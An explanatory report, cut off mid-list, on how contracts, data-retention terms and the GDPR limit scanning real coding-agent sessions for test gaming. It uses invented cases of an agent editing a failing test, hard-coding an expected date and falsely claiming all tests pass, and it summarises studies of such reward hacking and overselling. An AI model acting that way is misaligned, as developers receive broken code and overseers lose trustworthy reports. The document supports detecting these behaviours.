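# Privacy and data-retention limits on monitoring real users' coding-agent sessions

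## What a coding-agent session records and what a search for test gaming needs

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and reports back on a programming task. A developer gives it instructions in ordinary language. A session runs from the first instruction to the agent's last report. The session's transcript contains the prompts, the code, the commands and their output, the agent's replies, and any visible reasoning from the model.

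Software projects usually come with tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Agents sometimes make those tests pass, or report that they pass, without solving the task, a behavior called test gaming. Researchers usually treat it as a case of reward hacking, which *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines as finding ways to pass evaluation checks without completing the intended task.

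The obvious way to catch test gaming is to search session transcripts. But a transcript of real work also contains a company's source code and often other people's personal details, so contracts and privacy law restrict who may store and read it. How much those restrictions limit a search depends on which parts of the transcript the search needs.

### A failing date test

In an invented example, a developer at a British invoicing company tells the agent that the test for `parse_date` fails, that the company writes dates with the day first, and that the parser needs fixing. The agent opens the test file, where the test supplies `03/04/2025` and expects 3 April. It runs the project's 41 tests, and one fails because the function returned 4 March. The agent opens the parser and finds that the code reads the month first. It swaps the order and runs the tests again. All 41 pass, and the agent's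 last message reports the change and the result.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. The logs alternate between the developer's prompts and the agent's replies, with the agent's tool calls and their results in between. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. The collection holds about 2 million tool calls, roughly 110 per session, so the log of a fairly ordinary task can be long.

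Suppose the agent had left the parser alone and changed the test to expect 4 March. Deleting the test, skipping it or altering the stored output it compares against would have the same effect, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) groups all of these as test-oracle tampering. To find it, a search needs at least the line-by-line change to the test files and the developer's instruction. The instruction matters because some test edits are right. If the company had been American, the test would have been wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates repair from gaming by whether the edited test can still distinguish working code from broken code. Adding a required field that the sample data lacked is repair, while deleting the assertion that failed is gaming unless the user knowingly approved it.

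A count of test-file edits alone would therefore be misleading. Across eight models, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found 95 test episodes in which the agent edited a test file. In only 10 of them, the altered checker passed an answer that independent verification found wrong. The paper counts all 95 as reward hacking because it classifies episodes by the act rather than the outcome. A search for broken code that passed the altered checker would have 10 confirmed cases.

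Alternatively, the agent might have hard-coded the answer by adding a line to the parser such as `if text == "03/04/2025": return date(2025, 4, 3)`. The test file is unchanged and the tests pass, but the parser still misreads other dates, so the final message is accurate but incomplete. To detect this, a search needs both the change to the program and the text of the test, because the evidence is that the same value appears in both. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for constants that match the tests' expected values, conditions keyed to exactly the tests' inputs, and code that checks whether a test is running. It treats remarks by the agent such as "let me just make the test pass" as supporting evidence only.

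Test gaming is easier to detect in a benchmark, because its designers can write tests that the agent never sees. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, uses such hidden tests, and the hard-coded parser would fail one that used a new date. Nobody has hidden tests for a real user's invoicing program, so anyone searching real sessions for test gaming has to judge from the code.

Finally, the agent may report a pass that never happened. It swaps the order, then either skips the second test run or runs the tests and gets a failure, and in both cases writes that all 41 tests pass. To catch this, a search needs the final message and a complete list of commands with their output. Completeness is difficult to confirm. Under Transluce's rubric, "tests pass" is unsupported when no test run appears in the transcript, but a run that is missing from the log looks exactly like one that never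 took place. Agents also hand work to subagents, further agents that they start themselves, so the test run may be in a different record from the claim. Baumann and colleagues found that this happened in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

The same problem arose in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about the agent. The model repeatedly made the mistake of blaming the agent because something, such as a tool call, was missing from the log. A second check removed 46% of the extracted records, for this and other reasons.

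The table sets out what a search loses when a part of the transcript is missing.

| Missing part | Edited test | Hard-coded answer | Pass that never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files and changes to them | Nearly everything; only an admission by the agent remains | The expected value to compare with the code | Little |
| Changes to the program | Whether the agent also fixed the fault | Nearly everything | Little |
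| Commands and test output | Proof that the test failed before the edit | Little, since the pass is real | Any way to tell a true claim from a false one |
| Final message | Whether the agent disclosed the edit | Whether the agent disclosed the shortcut | The claim itself |
| Visible reasoning | Signs of intent | Signs of intent | Signs that the agent had registered the failure |

Storing only final messages would minimize the data kept but reveal few edited tests, since the submitted answer disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 episodes above. Reasoning is the part of a session that a search can most easily do without, and it may have to. Just over 6,600 of the almost 18,000 SWE-chat sessions include reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its reasoning.

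One session can also contain several forms of test gaming, so a search that stops at its first finding will undercount them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents a set of artificially generated agent runs that three software engineers reviewed by hand. About 39% of the runs contained more than one kind of hack, and the most common combination was modified tests and code aimed at particular test cases.

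### How often agents do this in real use

A scan is an automated search of transcripts for signs of a given behaviour, now often done by another AI model following written instructions. In human review, a person reads the content. NIST, the US standards agency, used both to look for cheating in agent evaluations. People validated each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but the agency warned that its tool could have missed others.

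Transluce provides the nearest thing to a rate of test gaming in real use. It scanned 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own internal work. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a rubric, a second model argued against every case judged severe, and the researchers spot-checked the results and revised the rubric. "Severe" meant flagrant or with serious consequences. Transluce found severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. It found severe overselling, in which the agent gives a misleadingly good account of what it did, in 1.8% of them.

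Neither number is a rate of test gaming. Monitor evasion includes disabling or deleting tests, but also merging code without the required approval, and the rubric's list of typical cases omits hard-coded answers. Overselling includes false claims about anything, not just tests. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Both figures also exclude milder cases, and the judge gave the lower severity rating when in doubt. Their sum, 3.7% of sessions, is an upper limit on the severe test edits and severe false reports that the scan could detect. The true share is probably well below that, because both categories include so much else.

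Of the 16,118 episodes that survived Tang and colleagues' second check, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise. These episodes are developer complaints, so the figure doesn't measure the share of sessions with false reports. It also misses the cases that matter most here, because a developer who believes a false report won't complain about it. In 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes, the log did not show the cause, so many of them could be honest mistakes.

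Benchmark rates don't fill the gap because they depend heavily on the tasks. In *EvilGenie*, agents gamed ambiguous problems far more often than clear ones. Evidence is scarcest for private commercial work. Both studies of real sessions rest largely on public open-source projects, and SWE-chat contains no proprietary enterprise code. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations but left Codex, API and Enterprise traffic out of its main results. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it knows less about how others use its model than about its own use, part of which it monitors.

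### What else the transcript holds

While working on its repair at the invoicing company, the agent also runs `git log` to see who last changed the parser, and the output lists colleagues' names and email addresses. It opens the sample data for the tests, which is a copy of real invoices with customers' names and addresses. To start the test database, it reads a settings file that contains a password. The transcript records all of this, along with the parser itself, which the company may regard as a trade secret. The names and addresses are personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. These are ordinary actions for a coding agent. In SWE-chat, commands to Git, the standard version-control program, and to GitHub make up 10.5% of the tool calls, and file reads make up another 14.7%.

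Chat logs contain personal details too, but names in them usually appear in sentences, which give name-recognition software context. Baumann and colleagues ran one such program, Microsoft's Presidio, over every prompt and reply, and used a second program, TruffleHog, to remove credentials such as access keys. Prompts and replies are the part of a session that most resembles chat. The invoices and the commit history appear in tool results, where the surrounding text provides much less context. "Smith" in a code file could be a customer, an invented sample, the file's author or half the name of an algorithm. An access key often has a recognisable format, but a password like `summer2024` looks like any other text.

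Removing personal data can also destroy evidence of test gaming. Because `03/04/2025` could be somebody's date of birth, a cautious filter would remove it from both the test and the parser, erasing the match that exposed the hard-coded answer. Using the same placeholder in both places preserves the match, but then the filter has to track each value through the whole session.

There is no such fix for proprietary code, because the scan has to examine the code itself. Tang and colleagues published their labels but withheld quotations that might contain code from projects without a permissive licence.

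### Where the copies are

The invoices that the agent read may now exist in several places besides the company's own database:

- The developer's machine. Agent programs can keep a local history, and add-ons make further copies. SpecStory saves chat histories as files inside the project folder, under `.specstory/history/`. Entire.io, the tool behind SWE-chat, writes them to a separate branch of the project's repository, so anyone who can fetch that branch can obtain the transcripts.
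- The employer's logs, if the company routes its developers' requests through a gateway that records them. In the contracts the employer is usually the customer, the organisation that buys the service and whose developers use it.
- The tool vendor, meaning the company whose editor or agent program passes the work to a model, such as Cursor or GitHub. With Claude Code, the tool vendor and the model provider are the same company.
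- A cloud reseller. Some customers reach Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and Anthropic refers them to those platforms' own retention policies.
- The model provider, the company that runs the model, whose servers receive whatever the agent sends to it.

The provider's copy of a session has the prompts and the tool results, but it won't show that the developer later ran the tests by hand and found them failing. A local history may show that but lack the model's reasoning.

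Session records on the developer's laptop and at the model provider also fall under different agreements. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request, with stated exceptions. In Anthropic's version for Claude Code, the exceptions are legal requirements and misuse of the service. The agreement covers requests made while logged in through the customer's ZDR organisation, so a developer who signs in with a personal account is not covered. It limits what Anthropic stores but does not apply to files on the developer's laptop, so a session under ZDR can leave a full transcript in the project folder and none at Anthropic.

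## Sorting sessions by the terms they run under

What a provider or tool vendor may do with its copy of a session depends first on the contract behind that session. Contracts deal with four permissions that people often confuse:

- Storing content after the service has answered the request.
- Scanning it by software, such as a classifier or another model, whether or not anyone stores it.
- Human review.
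- Model improvement, which is the use of the content to train models or develop the product.

A company needs permission to scan sessions for test gaming. It also needs permission for human review if people will check the scan's results, and permission for model improvement if it wants to train its next model not to game tests.

Contracts combine these permissions in different ways. Mistral's *Zero data retention* lists storage and training as separate controls, so a customer can refuse training without having zero data retention (ZDR). Under its own ZDR agreements, Anthropic ordinarily stores no content but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. For some API customers, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs but bars human review unless the law requires it. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, developers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through Cursor accept storage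 and possible human review, but not the use of their data for training or product improvement.

### What to check, and in what order

Sessions are sorted first by account type, because it determines which contract applies. If the invoicing company's developer who asked for the date parser fix signs in to Claude Code with a personal Free, Pro or Max plan, Anthropic's consumer terms apply, even though the code belongs to the company. If the developer uses a Team or Enterprise login, or an API key from a business account, the commercial terms apply. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes all consumer plans from zero data retention (ZDR). GitHub similarly separates Copilot's individual plans from Copilot Business and Enterprise. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the data processing agreement, which sets out Cursor's duties over personal data, does not apply to individual plans.

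The next thing to check is which product the session came from, since one account can give access to several. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API customers' conversations within 30 days, but products that let users save and resume a conversation keep it until the user deletes it. The 30 days are a deadline, so a transcript may be deleted sooner. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the default is to retain no conversation content, except for its most capable models. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so a customer who needs to know would have to ask.

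Some Anthropic products keep far more. Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents through Anthropic's API, normally keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives an organisation access to its own records, keeps transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years unless the organisation has set another period, though sessions under ZDR never enter that system. OpenAI's API keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it keeps the data behind some features, including stored conversations, until the customer deletes it.

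How long Copilot keeps data depends on where the developer uses it. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a November 2025 post on Microsoft's developer blog, lists three retention periods for Business and Enterprise customers: none for prompts in the editor, 28 days for prompts elsewhere, and the life of the account for coding-agent logs. GitHub (2026) then announced that chat on its website and mobile app would merge with the cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September 2026, and that those chats would also be kept for the life of the account. By November 2026, *When Your Copilot Session Follows You Everywhere, So Must Your Governance* (Sellers, 2026) described sessions that start on the website, continue on a phone and resume in an editor. It is unclear which retention period applies to such a session.

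When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, either the cloud company or the model's developer may handle the data. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud company handles it under its own terms. On Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, Anthropic handles it under the same retention policy as its own API. Knowing only that a customer uses Claude through Google Cloud therefore doesn't establish whose terms apply. The arrangement on Microsoft Foundry is less clear. Anthropic's API documentation names Anthropic as the company handling the data there, but its ZDR documentation for Claude Code refers Foundry customers to that platform's retention policies.

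Sessions within one organisation can run under different terms, depending on settings. An OpenAI customer approved for zero data retention (ZDR) can turn it on for one project and off for another. If a Cursor user supplies a personal API key, the provider's policy applies instead of Cursor's ZDR agreements, although the requests still pass through Cursor's servers.

The choice of model can also determine how long session data is kept. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention, or an approved alternative, for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. GitHub lists one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, as requiring retention by default, and GitHub (2026) keeps the model off until a Business or Enterprise administrator enables it. Under GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), any model that requires retention is likewise off by default. Once an administrator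 has enabled such a model, a developer can change a session's storage terms by switching models. Zed's *AI Privacy* makes a similar exception for covered models in the Zed code editor. In Cursor, a Fable request that trips a security guardrail goes automatically to Claude Opus, so a single session can contain requests under two retention rules.

Exceptions come last because they can override all the earlier answers. They matter most under ZDR.

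### How individual users give permission

From 28 August 2025, Anthropic let consumer users decide whether it could train models on their chats and Claude Code sessions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and new users choose at signup. Anthropic's *Data usage* sets retention at five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that the data kept for five years is de-identified. The permission applies only to sessions that the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. Turning it off stops future training on those sessions, but the data stays in any training run already under way.

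Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ to train models unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. Users who had already opted out of an earlier product-improvement setting stayed opted out. For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub cites its legitimate interest, rather than their consent, as the legal ground for developing AI. The announcement allows for more products to be added, and GitHub was also selling a Copilot Max plan by November 2026, so users on that plan would need to check the setting to see whether it applies to them.

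The data GitHub may collect includes prompts, code that the model saw, outputs that the developer accepted or modified, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub excludes private code stored on its servers ("at rest"), but not private code that Copilot processes while the developer works. It may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft but not with outside model providers, so this permission gives Anthropic no data to search from Copilot sessions that ran on Claude.

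In Cursor, one setting, Privacy Mode, controls several permissions. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when Privacy Mode is on, Cursor does not train on the customer's data and the model providers neither store it nor train on it, with exceptions for abuse and for models that require retention. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions to improve its features and train its models. It may also share prompts with the provider of the model the user selects, unless the account dates from before 15 October 2025. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and their administrators can lock it. Individuals can turn it on in the settings.

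None of these three switches lets a user agree to a search for the agent's faults while refusing training. A survey in Claude Code comes closer. After asking for a rating of the session, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript "to help us improve Claude Code". A user who agrees uploads the conversation, any subagent transcripts and the raw session log. Anthropic first removes recognisable access keys but leaves the source code intact. It keeps the upload for up to six months and is not permitted to train models on it.

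That upload is close to ideal for searching for test gaming because it includes both the source code and the subagent records. But the users are volunteers, and their sessions may not resemble everyone else's.

The table compares the main terms before exceptions. "December 2026" marks an undated page as it stood that month.

| Terms | Storage | Scanning and human review | Model training | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
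| Claude Code, consumer plan, training allowed (Anthropic) | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Classifiers flag policy violations | Yes | Choice offered since 28 August 2025 |
| Claude Code, consumer plan, training refused (Anthropic) | 30 days | Classifiers flag policy violations | No | Choice offered since 28 August 2025 |
| Claude API, standard commercial terms (Anthropic) | Deletion within 30 days | Classifiers flag policy violations | Only if the customer opts in | December 2026 |
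| Claude API or Claude Code under ZDR (Anthropic) | No content after the response | Anthropic keeps classifier results | No | December 2026 |
| OpenAI API, standard terms (OpenAI) | Abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features until deletion | Abuse monitoring | Only if the customer opts in | Training rule since 1 March 2023; the rest December 2026 |
| OpenAI API under ZDR (OpenAI) | No content in the logs | Image and file scan; manual review of suspected child abuse images | Only if the customer opts in | December 2026 |
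| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ (GitHub) | Collection for training, with no period in the announcement | Filters look for sensitive data | Yes, unless the user opts out | 24 April 2026 |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise, in the editor (jorgebalderas) | No prompts or suggestions | Automated checks before the request reaches the model | No | 13 November 2025 |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise, coding agent (jorgebalderas) | Life of the account | Automated checks before the request reaches the model | No | 13 November 2025 |
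| Copilot chat on the website and mobile app (GitHub) | Life of the account, up from 28 days | Automated checks before the request reaches the model | Depends on the plan | 28 September 2026 at the earliest |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on (Cursor) | None by model providers | Cursor and providers may run risk classifiers | No | December 2026 |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off (Cursor) | Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions | Some hosting companies may access inputs and outputs | Yes | December 2026 |

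The OpenAI rows apply only to the OpenAI API. If a developer signs in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, that account's terms apply instead.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a usage policy violation. Cursor's Privacy Mode has a similar exception: prompts that trigger an abuse detector may be stored for investigation. These stored sessions would make a poor sample for studying test gaming, because the classifiers select for suspected violations and ordinary work, such as fixing a date parser, should not trigger them.

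Anthropic also keeps classifier results under ZDR, even when it keeps no content. For flagged sessions outside ZDR, it may keep the scores for up to seven years, much longer than the text. Each score covers only what the classifier checked for, so if no classifier checked for edited tests when the request was processed, the saved scores can't be used to find them later.

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a user submits them. If the classifier detects a suspect image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review regardless of the customer's retention agreement. This scanning has little to do with test gaming, but it shows that "zero retention" still allows automatic scanning and, for these suspect images, human review.

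OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people review it. Legal duties are another exception to ZDR.

Other gaps come from using a product that the agreement doesn't cover. An Anthropic customer with ZDR on the API can still send a batch of requests, which Anthropic stores for 29 days, or upload a file, which by default stays until someone deletes it. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic does automatically disable certain features that need to store prompts or responses. ZDR doesn't cover work in the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for API customers. If a customer turns on metrics logging in Claude Code,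 usage statistics may also remain, though these are counts rather than transcripts.

Users can create long-lived copies themselves by sending feedback. The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. Anthropic keeps this copy for five years, even on standard commercial terms, under which it would otherwise delete the transcript within 30 days. An administrator can disable the command. Organisations with ZDR never see the survey's request for a transcript.

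### Two sessions in one company

Suppose the invoicing company has Claude Enterprise with ZDR for Claude Code. One developer uses the company account to have the agent fix the date parser. Anthropic keeps no transcript unless its systems flag the session. A colleague does similar work on a personal Max plan and has allowed training. Anthropic may keep that session in de-identified form for up to five years, including the company's code and anything the filters missed in the sample invoices. A scan of Anthropic's stored sessions could find an edited test in the second session but not in the first.

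A third developer might use an API key from a subsidiary. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, even within one account, so the subsidiary may still be on standard terms, with deletion within 30 days. The three developers may not notice any difference on screen.

For Copilot, the terms depend on who owns the repository as well as on the developer's plan. GitHub's training programme excludes data from enterprise-owned repositories. Data from a developer on a personal Pro plan should therefore be excluded when they work in such a repository, but might not be when they work on a personal copy of the code.

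Organisations try to prevent this mixing. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves only university-managed Copilot licences for institutional code. It allows a personal plan only if the user has disabled training and obtained written approval in advance. Anthropic offers a managed setting that requires developers to log in to their employer's organisation, and Cursor has one that keeps personal accounts off company devices. jorgebalderas recommends blocking Copilot Free with firewall rules, because not every editor has a built-in way to turn it off. These controls work only on devices or networks that the employer manages.

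### Whether the stated purposes cover a fault of the model

A provider that has stored a transcript still needs a purpose that justifies searching it. OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs are necessary to "enforce our Usage Policies and agreements and mitigate harmful uses of AI". Anthropic keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR) "in order to enforce our Usage Policy".

A usage policy binds customers and their users. At the invoicing company, the developer asked for a working parser and the agent changed the test instead. The developer broke no rule, and the agent isn't a party to the agreement, so there is nobody to enforce the policy against. "Harmful uses of AI" also most naturally refers to what people do with a model. On an ordinary reading, neither clause covers a search for test gaming. The exception would be a user who told the agent to fake the tests to deceive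 someone, since that user could be violating the policy.

Some of the wording is broader. Anthropic's general page on ZDR allows it to store content to "combat misuse or harm", while its page for Claude Code mentions only misuse. OpenAI may keep logs beyond 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". An agent can do harm without anyone misusing it, for instance by deleting a test that guards a payment system. A provider could reasonably argue that the word "harm" lets it look at such cases. That argument would be weak if applied to every small mistake, such as a misread date. OpenAI's clause also covers only how long the company may keep logs, not what else it may look for in them.

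For its API, Anthropic commits to retaining only what is technically necessary for a feature to work, and finding out afterwards whether the agent cheated isn't necessary in that sense. A provider might argue that checking whether its product works is part of running the service, and many customers would probably welcome the check. But the same argument would justify almost any research on customers' content, including research they chose commercial terms to avoid.

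Clauses about improvement fit a search for test gaming much better. When consumers allow training, Anthropic stores their data for five years to "support model development and safety improvements", and the search serves both purposes. GitHub's clause on product development includes "enhancing safety and security". For commercial customers, Anthropic may anonymise data for "research or statistical purposes", but only if the contract permits it, and proprietary code is hard to anonymise without destroying the evidence of gaming.

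For covered models, Anthropic requires storage and allows people to read the content. But Cursor describes Anthropic's reviews of Fable sessions as "harm-prevention reviews" and says that the data does not go to product improvement. That stated purpose covers serious harm more easily than a hard-coded date. None of the clauses quoted here mentions misbehaviour by the model itself. Providers could mention it in a few words, and customers would then know what they were accepting.

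## Deciding under the GDPR who may scan, for what purpose and on what ground

EU law may prohibit a search of transcripts even where a contract permits it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts the processing of personal data, and processing includes storing, reading and sorting. A scan therefore counts as processing even if no person sees the transcript and the software deletes it a second later.

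At another invented company, a furniture retailer in Hamburg, developers use Claude Code on Anthropic's standard commercial terms. A test of the delivery charges fails, and a developer asks the agent to fix the calculation. The test data are 200 real customer records with names, addresses and order totals. One record includes the note "uses a wheelchair, deliver to ground floor". The agent instead changes the expected charge in the test and reports that all tests pass. Suppose Anthropic wanted to scan sessions like this one to enforce its usage policy, to count how often its agent games tests, or to train a detector on the cases it finds.

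Whether the GDPR allows a scan of a transcript depends on whether the transcript contains personal data, who decides on the scan, whether the scan's purpose is compatible with the one the data was collected for, and which legal ground supports it. Checking these in order saves work, because a legal ground can't justify a scan that the provider has no right to decide on.

### Whether de-identified transcripts are still personal data

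The Hamburg transcript contains personal data about the 200 customers and about the developer, whose name is attached to the account and the code changes. De-identification removes names, account links and similar details, but the GDPR still applies if anyone can identify the people in the transcript by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether they are reasonably likely to use a method depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology.

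Pseudonymisation, a common partial measure, replaces each name with a code while somebody keeps the key separately. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the transfer of pseudonymised data in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), better known as EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name, and only the Board could match codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

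The Court agreed with the Supervisor on two points. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to name recipients depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The Court was less strict about pseudonymised data, which, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), are not always personal data for the party that receives them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* says this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* treats the ruling as directly relevant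 to private companies because that law and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

The same transcript can therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another:

- If Anthropic strips the account name from the Hamburg session but can still match the session to an account, the transcript remains personal data in its hands. Destroying the match wouldn't help while customers' names and addresses are still in the text.
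- An outside research group might receive the transcript with every name and address replaced, and without the key. The data may then not be personal for that group. In an earlier case, Breyer (2016), the Court excluded means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort. But code can itself be a clue. Anyone can paste a distinctive line into a search of public repositories and find its author, so transcripts of open-source work are hard to anonymise.
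- If the retailer replaces customer names before the agent sees them and keeps the key, the data remain personal for the retailer, whatever they are for Anthropic. It must still tell its customers who, or what kind of company, receives their data.

Anonymising is itself a form of processing, so a provider that anonymises transcripts before studying them must still show that it had a legal basis for doing so. The results of a scan are more likely to fall outside the GDPR than the transcripts scanned. For example, the finding that agents edited tests in 300 of 10,000 sessions is not personal data, although the software had to process personal data to produce it.

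### Who decides that the scan will happen

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, the controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them, under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses.

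Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* follows this pattern for business customers. It makes the customer the controller and Anthropic the processor, and limits Anthropic to processing personal data "to provide or maintain the Services", in compliance with the customer's documented instructions. Even if counting cases of test gaming is part of maintaining the service, the customer's instructions must also cover it. Those instructions include whatever the main agreement provides. If that agreement let Anthropic anonymise data for statistical purposes, the retailer would have instructed it to do at least that.

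OpenAI's terms raise the same question. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI may process customer data only on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts* reproduces an undated OpenAI clause that explicitly counted "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the services OpenAI provided on the customer's behalf. "Safety monitoring" could include checking whether an agent deletes tests, but next to "platform abuse" it more naturally means watching users.

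It also seems odd for a company to police its customer on that customer's behalf. The GDPR assigns roles according to who actually makes the decisions, so a regulator could disregard the role stated in the contract. If OpenAI alone decides what to look for, why, and what to do with the results, it looks like a controller.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the GDPR by deciding purposes and means for itself counts as the controller of that processing. Anthropic would then need its own legal ground, and would have to inform the people in the data and answer their requests. Becoming a controller doesn't undo the infringement, so a provider can't ignore its instructions and then justify the scan by claiming a legitimate interest.

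The retailer has two cleaner options. It can instruct Anthropic to scan its sessions for test gaming and report the results. Anthropic then remains a processor, and the retailer needs a legal ground for the scanning and must follow the rules on monitoring employees. Alternatively, the retailer can authorise Anthropic to reuse the data for Anthropic's own purpose. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explained in January 2022 guidance how such reuse can be lawful. The customer must first test whether the specific reuse is compatible with the original purpose, then authorise it in writing and inform the people concerned. It can't give blanket permission for any future reuse. The processor becomes a controller for the new purpose and needs its own legal ground. The guidance is a sensible reading of the GDPR, though it doesn't bind a German regulator.

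If the provider hires another company to review transcripts on the customer's behalf, that company is a sub-processor. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers give a general authorisation for sub-processors and have 30 days to object after notice of a new one. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list April 2025 update* (2025) allowed OpenAI to share samples with moderation contractors only after its models had flagged the content as violating its policies. That permission wouldn't cover the random sample of ordinary sessions needed to count how often agents game tests.

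On a consumer plan, the provider is usually the controller because it decides the purposes from the start, so it doesn't need a customer's instructions to scan sessions. It still needs a legal ground and a purpose compatible with the one it collected the data for. The user's code may also contain personal data about other people.

### Whether the new purpose fits the old one

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them later in an incompatible way. Article 6(4) requires the controller to judge whether a new purpose is compatible by weighing its link to the original purpose, the context in which the data were collected, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The controller can skip this assessment if those people consent to the new purpose or a suitable law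 allows it.

The Hamburg customers gave their addresses so that the retailer could deliver furniture. Copying the records into test data was already a new use, and perhaps a careless one, because invented records would have tested the delivery charges equally well. A provider's scan is even further from the original purpose. However, checking whether software calculates delivery charges honestly has some link to delivering furniture, and a scan that produces only a count has practically no consequences for a customer.

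Counting also has an advantage under Article 5(1)(b), which treats later use of data for statistics or scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. The GDPR's recitals, its explanatory preamble, describe a statistical purpose as one that produces aggregate results, which nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. Measuring how often the agent edits tests fits that description well, but identifying which developers accept edited tests does not.

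Training a detector is harder to justify this way, because it produces a working tool. A provider could call the training scientific research, which the recitals interpret broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. But the condition would restrict little if every improvement to a commercial product counted as research. A study with a stated question, a protocol and published results is much easier to defend as research than a routine training run.

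### Which legal ground supports the scan

Every controller needs one of the grounds in Article 6. For a scan, the realistic candidates are consent, contract and legitimate interests.

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given. A person on a consumer plan can consent to a scan of their own data, but an employee usually can't consent freely to something the employer wants, because refusing may have bad consequences for them. Neither can consent for the retailer's customers, so a developer's consent is never enough for a transcript that contains other people's records.

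The contract ground applies only where processing is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. The retailer has a contract with Anthropic, but the developer and the furniture customers don't. A user on a personal plan also has a contract, and a check that warned this user about an edited test could form part of the service. Collecting statistics about everyone's sessions is harder to justify on this ground. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in its Guidelines 2/2019 that improving a service is generally not necessary for performing the contract to provide it.

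That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB set out how the test applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The test has three steps:

1. The controller identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include detecting fraudulent content or behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system.
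2. The controller shows that the processing is necessary. It must actually serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so.
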